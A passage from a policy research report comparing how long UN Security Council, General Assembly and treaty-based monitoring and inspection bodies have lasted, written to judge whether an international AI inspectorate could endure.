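One practical objection to a permanent inspectorate was that other governments would have to pay for it, as RFE/RL pointed out. Iraq had paid for UNMOVIC because it had lost a war. Critics could also fairly ask what the inspectors would do most of the time, since Findlay himself described enforced inspections like those in Iraq as relatively rare. UNMOVIC's years in New York suggest how a standing staff might spend the time between inspections. The smaller proposals answer this objection better than Findlay's does, because a roster and a few planners cost little to keep idle.

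None of the proposals solved the problem of access, since each permanent member could still veto inspections of its own territory or an ally's. UNMOVIC could also continue unchanged without a vote, while giving it a worldwide role required a new resolution, which the United States could block.

### The four tests, period by period

UNMOVIC met all four tests at most for the 111 days of inspections, and even then it only half met the last one.

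| Period | Exists in law | Access | Money and staff | States rely on its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 to November 2002 | Yes | None | Yes | No new findings from Iraq |
| November 2002 to March 2003 | Yes | Yes, with problems over interviews and flights | Yes | Divided: France and Russia want more inspections, the United States and Britain invade |
| March 2003 to June 2007 | Yes | None | Yes, on a smaller scale | Hardly: the Council relies on letters from three governments to close the file |
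| July 2007 to February 2008 | Mandate over, office still open | None | Enough to close down | No |

Governments did not rely on the inspectors even though the inspectors had been right. The Iraq Survey Group searched for far longer, with many more people, and confirmed what UNMOVIC had reported. When the Security Council decided to close UNMOVIC, it still relied mainly on assurances from the two governments that had disregarded the commission's findings in 2003.

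UNMOVIC was dormant twice, and its survival was useful the first time. When Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in 2002, the Council already had a trained inspectorate with a plan and a list of sites, so it did not have to build one while American troops gathered in the Gulf. Annual renewals would have put the commission at risk, since three permanent members had abstained when the Council created it and might have demanded concessions on sanctions every year. During the second dormant period, UNMOVIC kept its inspectors trained for more than four years, but neither the occupying governments nor the elected Iraqi government that followed would let them back in.

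## What happened to UN monitoring bodies whose mandates had to be renewed?

UNMOVIC lasted because the Security Council would have had to vote to close it. Most of the Council's monitoring bodies have renewable mandates instead. Of five that dealt with weapons of mass destruction or mass atrocities, four have ended. Russia vetoed the renewal of the bodies for Syria and North Korea. Iraq asked the Council to close a third. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ended a fourth, which Western governments later tried and failed to revive. The fifth, the 1540 Committee, has a mandate until November 2032.

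### Chemical attacks in Syria

By early 2015 an OPCW fact-finding mission had concluded that someone was repeatedly using chlorine as a weapon in Syria, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. Russia and the United States proposed a body that could, and on 7 August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously agreed to create the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM). *Resolution 2235 (2015)* required the JIM to identify those responsible, including governments, "to the greatest extent feasible". Syria had to give it full access to any place, person or material that the JIM had reasonable grounds to consider relevant. The JIM's term was one year, which the Council could extend.

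By autumn 2016 the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) had blamed the Syrian government for three chemical attacks and Islamic State for using sulphur mustard. Russia said it was sceptical of the JIM's report but still voted to extend its mandate for another year, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2319 (2016), Security Council Extends Mandate of Mechanism* (2016). The American ambassador, Samantha Power, argued that the JIM was deterring attacks, because the number of alleged attacks had fallen since it began work. The timing is consistent with her argument but doesn't prove that the JIM caused the fall.

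The JIM's renewal came late, after a stopgap extension of less than three weeks, and the uncertainty disrupted its work. Uruguay's ambassador later told the Council that the JIM had taken six months to be ready to work again and that many of its experienced staff had left.

The United States tried to avoid a repeat by calling the next vote early, on 24 October 2017. The JIM was due to report two days later on a sarin attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia wanted to postpone the vote until 7 November so that members could discuss the report first. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records that Russia lost its motion to postpone by 4 votes to 8, then vetoed a one-year extension that 11 members supported. In its report, the JIM held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack and Islamic State responsible for a mustard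 attack at Umm Hawsh, according to NTI.

On 16 November Russia vetoed a revised American draft. Bolivia put a Russian draft to the vote, but it won only four votes. The next day Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow more talks. Twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, and the mandate ran out at midnight. About 60 alleged attacks were still awaiting examination.

Russia said it objected to the JIM's methods. Its draft criticised the JIM for not visiting attack sites and for gaps in the chain of custody for evidence, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. These complaints had some substance. The JIM had cited security and the passage of time as reasons for not visiting the sites, and China and Egypt also wanted better methods. But Japan's draft, which would have extended the mandate by a month, asked for proposals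 on reforming the JIM in wording the United States called virtually identical to Russia's own. Russia replied that it had already ruled out a brief extension that left the flaws in place, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). A government that wanted better investigations would have lost little by accepting the extra month.

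The JIM's findings had also stopped leading to action before its mandate expired. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on people and organisations involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme.

### Sanctions on North Korea

The Council created the Panel of Experts on North Korea in 2009, under resolution 1874, to help the committee of Council members that oversees the sanctions. The panel's eight experts had no right to enter North Korea, so they worked from material such as satellite images, shipping data and information from governments. They reported twice a year, and the Council renewed their mandate unanimously for 14 years.

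The Security Council was due to vote on 22 March 2024 on renewing the mandate of its Panel of Experts on North Korea. Members postponed the vote to allow more negotiation, but according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), the extra days apparently produced no new text. On 28 March, 13 members voted to renew the mandate for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. The mandate expired on 30 April.

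Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. It told the Council that the panel relied on newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs and had become a Western weapon. It also complained that the sanctions had no end date. The United States said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations. The veto came weeks after the panel said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between Moscow and Pyongyang (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*). South Korea accused Russia of using North Korean munitions and missiles in Ukraine.

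Both explanations are probably true. Russia could not end the sanctions by itself, but it could use the panel's renewal to bargain. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, Russia wanted a one-year limit on all the sanctions in return for renewing the panel. China agreed that sanctions should not be indefinite. The panel's supporters refused the limit, although Malta's delegate said they had offered other concessions, including making the panel's midterm report confidential.

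The sanctions and the committee survived because neither has an expiry date, but the Council has been slow to choose the committee's chair. It did not agree on a chair for 2025 until May of that year, and the committee still had no chair for 2026 when Security Council Report published its *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

### Islamic State's crimes in Iraq

In September 2017 the Council created an investigative team, UNITAD, to collect evidence of Islamic State's crimes in Iraq. The resolution provided for a review after two years and made any extension depend on a request from Iraq or another government that had asked for the team's help. After that the Council extended the team's mandate a year at a time.

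Iraq, rather than any permanent member of the Security Council, tried to end UNITAD. In a letter to the Council before the September 2023 renewal, it asked for one more year "without the possibility of extension", according to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNITAD)* (2024). Iraq wanted the team to hand over all the evidence it had gathered in the country, stop giving evidence to other governments and disclose what it had already given them. The team had been reluctant to pass evidence to Iraqi courts, which can impose the death penalty.

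The Council agreed unanimously to extend UNITAD's mandate until 17 September 2024 "only". In March 2024 UNITAD sent the Council a plan for closing down, and by the deadline it had left Iraq. Iraq Business News' *UN ISIL Investigation concludes its work in Iraq* (2024) reports that UNITAD's last head, Ana Peyró Llopis, said in her closing statement that the work would be complete only when the last victim received truth and justice. The Council had ended the investigation because the Iraqi government wanted it to end, and UNITAD could hardly have continued in Iraq against the government's wishes.

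### Sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council set up its Panel of Experts on Iran in June 2010, under resolution 1929, for one year, and renewed it five times. The last renewal, *Resolution 2224 (2015)*, passed unanimously on 9 June 2015 and extended the panel's mandate until 9 July 2016. Five weeks after the vote, Iran and six world powers concluded the nuclear deal.

The UN panel of experts on Iran sanctions did not complete its final term. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) records that on 16 January 2016, when the nuclear deal took effect, the Security Council terminated seven resolutions on Iran, including those that had created and last renewed the panel. No permanent member had to use a veto, because all five had agreed to replace the sanctions with the arrangements in resolution 2231.

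Britain, France and Germany maintain that they restored the sanctions, the committee that oversees them and the panel when they used the deal's snapback mechanism in 2025, according to Security Council Report. Russia, China and Iran reject this. In March 2026 the United States, which held the Council presidency, scheduled a meeting on the committee's work despite Russian objections. *Security Council divisions deepen over 1737 Committee and the snapback dispute* (Basu Sharma, 2026) reports that the United States accused Russia and China of obstructing the committee.

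Western governments say snapback restored six of the seven resolutions. The seventh was the panel's last renewal, which would have run out in 2016 anyway. The revived panel therefore rested on the 2010 resolution, which gave it an initial term of one year. That probably explains why the United States sought an extension in September 2026. Russia and China, which had already kept every seat on the panel empty, vetoed the extension. The two sides still disagree about whether the panel existed during that year, but no panel is operating now.

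### Keeping weapons from terrorists

The UN Security Council set up the 1540 Committee in April 2004. The committee tracks whether states have passed the laws that resolution 1540 requires, and helps arrange assistance for those that need it. All 15 Council members sit on it, and a group of experts supports them. States disagreed about whether the Council could impose such laws, but they have kept the committee going.

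The 1540 Committee's first term was two years, and the Security Council then renewed it for two, three and ten years. In 2021 and early 2022 the Council extended it by only ten and then nine months, while members completed a review of its work. The talks on the next renewal were difficult, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), but on 30 November 2022 the Council unanimously extended the mandate by ten years.

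### Why the 1540 Committee survived

| Body | Founded, and length of term | Last vote on its mandate | Does it name violators? | Is a permanent member or its ally exposed? | Does the host consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIM (Syria) | August 2015; one year, renewed in 2016 | 17 November 2017: 12 to 2, China abstaining; Russian veto | Yes | Yes, Russia's ally Syria | Formally, but with disputes over its findings |
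| Panel on North Korea | 2009; one year, renewed annually | 28 March 2024: 13 to 1, China abstaining; Russian veto | Yes | Yes, Russia itself | No, but it worked from outside |
| UNITAD (Iraq) | September 2017; review after two years, then annual renewals | September 2023: unanimous, for a final year | Yes, members of Islamic State | No | Until 2023 |
| Panel on Iran | June 2010; one year, renewed annually until the deal ended it | 17 September 2026: 11 in favour; Russian and Chinese vetoes | Yes | Yes, Iran's partner Russia | No, but it worked from outside |
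| 1540 Committee | April 2004; nine months to ten years | 30 November 2022: unanimous, until 2032 | No | No | Yes, it visits by invitation |

Naming violators was not enough by itself to end a body's mandate. UNITAD spent years gathering evidence against members of Islamic State, whom no permanent member had any reason to protect. The JIM also blamed Islamic State for some attacks, but its findings against the Syrian government put its renewal at risk.

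Whether a body exposes a permanent member or its ally is a better guide to the vetoes. The JIM reported on Syria, which Russia was defending, and the North Korea panel was looking into Russia's own arms trade. The revived Iran panel would have monitored a ban on Iranian arms exports that the United States accuses Russia of breaking. But Russia did not veto the JIM's renewal in 2016, even though the investigators had already blamed Syria. Because the mandate had to be renewed every year, Russia could tolerate the investigators until their work did it more harm than a veto would.

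The host's consent mattered most for UNITAD, which needed to work inside Iraq. The North Korea panel lasted almost 15 years without North Korea's consent.

The 1540 Committee avoids all these difficulties. It examines laws, does not investigate suspected violations, and relies on governments to report what they have done. All five permanent members also want to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Good relations between them cannot explain the committee's survival, because the Council extended its mandate on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The ten-year renewal also came during the war, 16 months before Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel. The committee's mandate is secure, but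 it does much less than an inspectorate would.

Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially since the only body that survived differs from the three vetoed ones in several ways. The two sanctions panels and the 1540 Committee had no right of entry, so they are imperfect guides to how long an inspection body would last. The JIM and UNITAD are closer comparisons, but both investigated past crimes rather than monitoring an industry.

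The selection of cases also makes renewable mandates look more fragile than they are. The Council renews many expert panels without much trouble, and some end because their work is finished. In May 2016 it lifted its sanctions on Liberia after 13 years and closed the expert panel too. Even the North Korea panel lasted longer than either Iraq commission.

The North Korean case provides the best evidence that an expiry date matters. Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, was hostile to the sanctions, the committee and the panel in the same month, but it could end only the panel because only the panel's mandate was due to expire.

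### A replacement inside the OPCW

After each Russian veto over Syria and North Korea, other governments moved the work out of the Security Council. In June 2018 the member states of the OPCW, where no member can veto decisions, voted 82 to 24, with Russia against, to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later (OPCW, 2026).

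The new team kept most of the JIM's task and could use the fact-finding mission's evidence. It also had some backing from the Security Council, because a 2013 resolution still required Syria to cooperate with the OPCW. But unlike the JIM, it was not a joint body with the UN and Russia had not helped create it, which made its findings easier for Syria and Russia to reject. When the team blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib, Syria called the report "fabricated" and referred to the "so-called" team, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

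In practice the team had less access than the JIM, which had visited the Shayrat airbase in October 2017. For its first five and a half years, the team could not enter Syria and had to rely on samples, satellite images and witnesses it could reach outside the country. The Syrian government fell in December 2024, and in February 2025 a member of the team was able to enter Syria for the first time, as part of a delegation that met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa.

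In its fifth report, in January 2026, the team found that the former government's forces had carried out a chlorine attack in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, which injured 35 named people. According to Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*, the OPCW said it was the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations, and praised the new authorities for giving "full and unfettered access". By then the team had attributed six attacks to the former government's forces.

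The attack at Kafr Zeita happened while the JIM existed, and the finding came more than eight years after it closed. An investigation can wait for a change of government if someone preserves the evidence, but inspectors trying to prevent an attack can't wait that long.

### A replacement run by eleven governments

The United States began looking for another way to monitor the sanctions on North Korea soon after the 2024 veto. In October that year, 11 governments formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes the team as a voluntary group. The team's steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025.

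The team has almost as much access as the UN panel had, because the panel could not enter North Korea either. The team draws on information from governments, private companies and public sources. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the team's second report, on North Korean hackers and IT workers abroad, one of the most comprehensive accounts of the subject. The sanctions the team monitors still bind every UN member.

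The UN panel acted for the Security Council and could ask any government for information on that basis. The new team has no such standing, and Russia and China, whose experts sat on the UN panel, have no part in it. Its 11 members include three permanent members of the Council, but all are either the United States or its allies and close partners. North Korea calls the team's activities "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. It disliked the UN panel too, but governments that belong to neither camp now have more reason to question whether the reports are impartial.

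In return, the team is protected from the veto. It needs no Council vote to continue, so Russia cannot demand a confidential report or an end to the sanctions in exchange for keeping it going. It can last as long as its members are willing to fund it and share their intelligence.

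## Do General Assembly bodies and treaty bodies last longer?

No permanent member can use its veto to end a General Assembly body or a treaty body, and several of both kinds have lasted for decades. Their access has been much harder to protect, because neither kind can force a government to admit inspectors. Disputes over access tend to go to the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto.

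### Three creations of the Assembly

The UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, began as a temporary office. The General Assembly adopted its statute in December 1950, with the Soviet Union and its allies voting against, and gave it a three-year mandate from 1 January 1951. The Assembly then renewed the mandate for five years at a time until December 2003, when it dropped the time limit and continued the agency "until the refugee problem is solved".

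UNHCR took over much of its work from the International Refugee Organization (IRO), a treaty body whose constitution states had ratified. The IRO had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949. Its members shut it down in 1952, although Europe still had many refugees. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) explains that governments no longer saw a reason to cooperate in that form and wrote off what they had invested. The IRO's officials were unable to resist the closure.

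The Assembly has also created an investigative body against a permanent member's wishes. In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to refer the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court. On 21 December 2016 the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which collects evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepares files for prosecutors. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers, partly because the Council was already dealing with Syria. The IIIM has nonetheless outlasted the Council's investigative body, the JIM.

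The IIIM could not work inside Syria while Bashar al-Assad was in power. It gathered material from witnesses abroad, activists, governments and other UN bodies, and answered several hundred requests for help from national prosecutors, many of them in Europe. This worked because the crimes had already happened and refugees had taken much of the evidence out of the country. The IIIM's head went to Damascus in December 2024, two weeks after Assad fell, to ask the new authorities for permission to work there.

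The Secretary-General's Mechanism, which is smaller still, investigates the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons when any member state reports it. The Assembly gave the Secretary-General this task in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the next year. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors. Governments nominate experts and laboratories, the UN's disarmament office keeps the roster, and each team exists only for the duration of its investigation.

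Syria's government asked for such an investigation in March 2013, then spent five months negotiating with the UN over where the team could go. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta. Within four weeks the team had confirmed that sarin was used, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired the rockets.

The procedure costs very little between cases, so nobody gains much by abolishing it. But it saves money by not keeping inspectors in the country, so a team needs the government's agreement before it can start, and evidence of a chemical or biological attack doesn't last long.

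### No veto, but no guaranteed money

An Assembly body can survive the opposition of powerful states even if its mandate has to be renewed. The Assembly created UNRWA, its agency for Palestinian refugees, in 1949 and has renewed its mandate ever since. In December 2025 it extended the mandate to June 2029, with the United States and Israel voting against. The renewals kept UNRWA legally in existence, but they could not make Israel cooperate. Israel had already banned the agency from operating on Israeli territory and forbidden its own officials to deal with it, and the United States, once the agency's largest donor, had stopped funding it.

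Voluntary funding gives donors power over an agency that their votes in the Assembly do not. Under UNHCR's statute, the UN budget covers only administrative costs, and donations cover the rest. After the United States and other governments cut their aid in 2025, UNHCR announced that it would eliminate about 3,500 posts. The IIIM also relied on donations at first. The Assembly moved it to the regular budget from 2020, after Russia and Syria failed to block the money in committee.

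Funding from the regular budget is less secure than it used to be. In January 2026 Guterres warned member states of an "imminent financial collapse". Unpaid dues had reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and the United States owed most of that. UN rules make the shortage worse by requiring the organisation to credit governments for unspent money, even when it could not spend the money because governments had not paid it.

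New investigations are easy to postpone. In February 2025 the Human Rights Council ordered a commission of inquiry into abuses in eastern Congo, and months later the UN still lacked the cash to start it. An Assembly inspectorate for AI would face the same problem in its first year, when it most needed to hire. Its largest contributor could delay its work by paying late. Under the Charter, a country loses its Assembly vote only when it owes two full years of dues, and the Assembly can let it keep voting if it could not help falling behind.

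In January 2026 the United States also announced that it was leaving 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities. Many of the 31 are subsidiary organs, which states do not join, so leaving them can only mean staying away from meetings and withholding voluntary contributions.

### How a treaty protects inspectors

People designing an institution for AI often start from the IAEA. Morse (2025) warns that this can lead to a poor fit because they overlook differences in politics and in what states want. The IAEA is still the obvious example for studying what a treaty adds.

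The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute has been in force since 1957, and neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly can repeal it. A board of 35 states oversees the inspectors and decides by vote, and no member has a veto. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years. Member states must contribute to the agency's budget, which is separate from the UN's and exceeds €400 million a year.

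That statute keeps the agency in existence, but by itself it gives inspectors access to few sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a further treaty with the IAEA, called a safeguards agreement. Under these agreements, facilities list all their nuclear material by type, quantity and location. Inspectors then compare the lists with their own measurements, open sources and information from other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). States consent to inspections once, in advance, instead of visit by visit.

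The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five permanent members of the Security Council as nuclear powers, and it does not require them to accept inspections. They have instead volunteered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian facilities that they select.

The OPCW has gone further with the same five states. All 193 of its members accept inspections, and its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared chemical weapons. Its governing board, the Executive Council, has 41 members and takes important decisions by a two-thirds majority. Russia lost its seat in the November 2023 election.

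The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets one member demand a "challenge inspection" of another. Unusually, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No government has ever demanded one. Most would rather not formally accuse another state, and some may fear a challenge in return.

The OPCW's largest task was long to verify the destruction of declared chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, but the organisation carried on inspecting the chemical industry because the Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date.

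A treaty does not protect a body from its biggest contributor, though. The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and in 2002 it accused the organisation's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, of mismanagement and pressed for his removal. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani believed the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there before the war. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but the OPCW had already replaced him.

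Treaties are also slow to update. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but some of the weaker systems that preceded them missed serious violations. The IAEA's original safeguards concentrated on sites that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. After secret sites were discovered in Iraq, governments negotiated an Additional Protocol with wider rights of access. Each country has to accept it separately, and some still have not.

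### When a state refuses

North Korea let IAEA inspectors in under a safeguards agreement in 1992, and they soon found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. North Korea left the agency in 1994, but the safeguards agreement stayed in force, and inspectors remained to watch a reactor that the country had shut down under a deal with the United States. The government ordered them out, and they left on 31 December 2002, shortly before North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

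The agency's board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003. China and Russia opposed sanctions, and the Council adopted no resolution on North Korea until July 2006, after a series of missile launches. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test that October. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. Since then the agency has had to rely largely on satellite images.

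The IAEA lost access to one country but kept its staff, its budget and its work nearly everywhere else. An inspectorate that covers most of the world can survive such a loss, but one with only a few important places to inspect might have little left to do after losing access to one.

Iran reduced inspectors' access without leaving the treaty. Its secret nuclear work came to light in 2002, and the 2015 deal gave inspectors extensive rights. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran kept complying for a time after the United States withdrew in 2018, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

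On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the finding but had no veto. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. In early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left.

Some inspectors returned in August 2025 to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power plant. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards wider inspections, but Iran dropped the agreement after European governments moved to restore UN sanctions. In November the agency reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's declared nuclear material. Before the war it had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons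 grade.

The IAEA can report such a breach, but its statute leaves the stronger remedies to the Security Council, whose permanent members remain split over the Iran sanctions. Both cases therefore ended up at the Security Council, which the treaty route was supposed to avoid.

A major power can refuse inspections with even less risk. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty reached its expiry date in February 2026, and there was no international inspectorate that could have continued the inspections.

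### An organisation without its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

In November 1996, without waiting for those ratifications, the signatories adopted a resolution founding a preparatory commission, which set up in Vienna and began to build the monitoring system. Baker describes a network of about 300 stations whose sensors pick up waves and airborne particles from nuclear explosions, so that analysts can work out where a test happened. The network detected all six North Korean tests, although North Korea has never signed the treaty.

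The preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban treaty has worked for 30 years under a resolution and a treaty that is not yet in force. It has its own budget, funded by the signatories, and no UN organ can abolish it. It also needs little access, since a sensor in one country can detect an explosion in another. But it cannot use its most intrusive power, sending inspectors to a suspected test site, until the treaty enters into force. The states withholding ratification have blocked these inspections, although the commission still takes measurements.

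### What is known about how organisations die

Political scientists' estimates of how often international organisations cease to exist depend heavily on how they define an organisation as having ended. Dijkstra and Debre cite Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that 218 of the 561 organisations founded since 1815 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. Nearly half of those 218 had merged with another organisation or been replaced by a successor.

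Dijkstra and Debre used a list of 534 organisations and a narrower definition. They counted an organisation as dead if it had fewer than three members, had gone ten years without a plenary meeting or had lost its secretariat. They did not count organisations that had continued under another name or inside another body. By that measure, 140 had died, or 26 per cent.

Major organisations died much less often than others. Dijkstra and Debre call an organisation major if at least half the world's states belong to it, if it has strong powers such as adjudication, or if it employs at least 50 people. Only 10 per cent of major organisations had died, compared with 33 per cent of the rest. Among those with 50 or more staff, 5 per cent had died. Some of this difference may arise because organisations that governments find useful are more likely both to survive and to attract members and money. After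 checking individual records, Dijkstra and Debre raised their count of dead major organisations from 16 to 21.

War and upheaval have ended many international organisations, and *What Kills International Organizations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) identifies external shocks as a leading cause. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's earlier figures suggest that technical organisations survive better than security organisations. An AI inspectorate would be partly a technical organisation and partly a security one.

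An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and nearly 38 per cent as "zombies", which still operate but make no progress on their mandates. She linked vitality to whether a secretariat could attract good staff and act freely. Her measure only suits trade bodies, because it classes an active organisation as a zombie if its members trade less with one another than their economies and geography would predict, so the share of zombies among inspectorates could be quite different.

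A dormant organisation is sometimes worth funding. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, points out that an organisation with minimal operations can cheaply preserve its legal authority and expertise until politics change. UNMOVIC did this before inspections resumed in 2002.

International organisations usually survive a member's departure. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) examined 532 organisations in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* and found that withdrawals on average did not raise the risk of death, although the exit of a founding member did. The exit of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, possibly because it prompted reforms or because the state later came back. An inspection body might therefore survive a powerful member's exit but lose access to the country it most needed to inspect.

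Staff can sometimes improve an organisation's chances of survival, as Perricos tried to do at UNMOVIC. *The Survival of International Organizations* (Dijkstra and von Allwörden, 2025) found that officials' ability to respond to a threat to their organisation depended on leadership, internal structure and outside contacts. It drew on six cases and more than 100 interviews.

These studies cannot show whether a treaty body lasts longer than one created by resolution. The main dataset in this field leaves out bodies created by another organisation, so UNHCR, UNSCOM and the IIIM are missing from it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also excluded such bodies, because states usually belong to them by belonging to the parent organisation. The death rates therefore cover only organisations that states founded directly, and there is no matching rate for subsidiary organs.

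The counts also leave out treaties that never produced an inspectorate. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification system over worries about proprietary information. If someone uses a biological weapon, governments can still turn to the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the Assembly created by resolution.

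### Is a treaty the more durable basis?

A treaty clearly protects a body's legal existence better than a renewable Council mandate does, but it has less of an advantage over an Assembly resolution. A majority of the Assembly could abolish UNHCR at any time, but in 75 years no majority has wanted to. UNHCR's predecessor, the International Refugee Organization, was created by treaty, yet its members closed it after a few years. Demand for the work seems to have mattered more than the legal form.

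A treaty helps most with access. The IAEA carries out thousands of inspections and other checks a year without negotiating each one, while the IIIM waited eight years to enter Syria. A state that blocks treaty inspectors also breaks its own promise, which makes the refusal harder to excuse. But states can leave a treaty, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. Inspectors lost access to North Korea and much of Iran when suspicion was highest.

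Treaty bodies also have steadier funding, because members owe them contributions directly and the UN's cash shortage does not reduce their funds. But the United States is the largest contributor to the IAEA and the OPCW as well as to the UN, so a separate budget would not protect inspectors if the United States did not pay.

The record on reliance is mixed. Boards without a veto can endorse findings that a permanent member dislikes, and they can impose some penalties. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks. Stronger penalties require the Security Council. The IIIM depends on the Council less than the treaty bodies do, because it gives its files to prosecutors and courts, which can act on them without a permanent member's approval.

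## Would the conditions that kept such bodies alive hold for AI?

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC inspected Iraq after it had lost a war and while it was under an embargo. The main developers of frontier AI are in the United States and China, and either government can veto a Security Council resolution that would send inspectors to them. An AI inspectorate would also have to find money and engineers, define its task and protect the information it collected, mostly in worse conditions than the Iraq commissions faced. A few things would be easier, mainly because inspectors could do much of the work remotely.

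### Has the Council ever inspected a permanent member?

No Security Council body appears ever to have inspected a permanent member against its will, which is unsurprising, since that member could have vetoed the inspections. The 1540 Committee made its first country visit to the United States, in September 2011, at the US government's invitation. The expert panel on North Korea came closest to an unwelcome inspection when it investigated Russia's arms trade with Pyongyang from outside Russia. Within weeks, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal.

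Treaty inspectors have had similar trouble. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the OPCW opened no official investigation into Russia's conduct. The organisation did test samples that Ukraine supplied and found a riot-control agent in them, but it did not say who was responsible.

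Both Cold War superpowers accepted foreign inspectors when the arrangement was mutual. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it, to check that the Soviet Union had stopped making the banned missiles. They stayed for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

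Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari treat Votkinsk as one of several models for inspecting AI in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published in June 2026 by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies disarmament. They used a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties the two sides inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties relied on an international organisation's inspectors 47 per cent of the time.

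Andersson Sundén and colleagues take the second figure as support for an international AI inspectorate, since hundreds of states cannot each inspect all the others. But two countries build most frontier models, so the bilateral pattern may be the better guide. If the United States and China admitted each other's inspectors, each would see its rival's data centres in return. UN inspections would be a weaker bargain for them, because every other government could read the reports.

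### Where the permanent members stand

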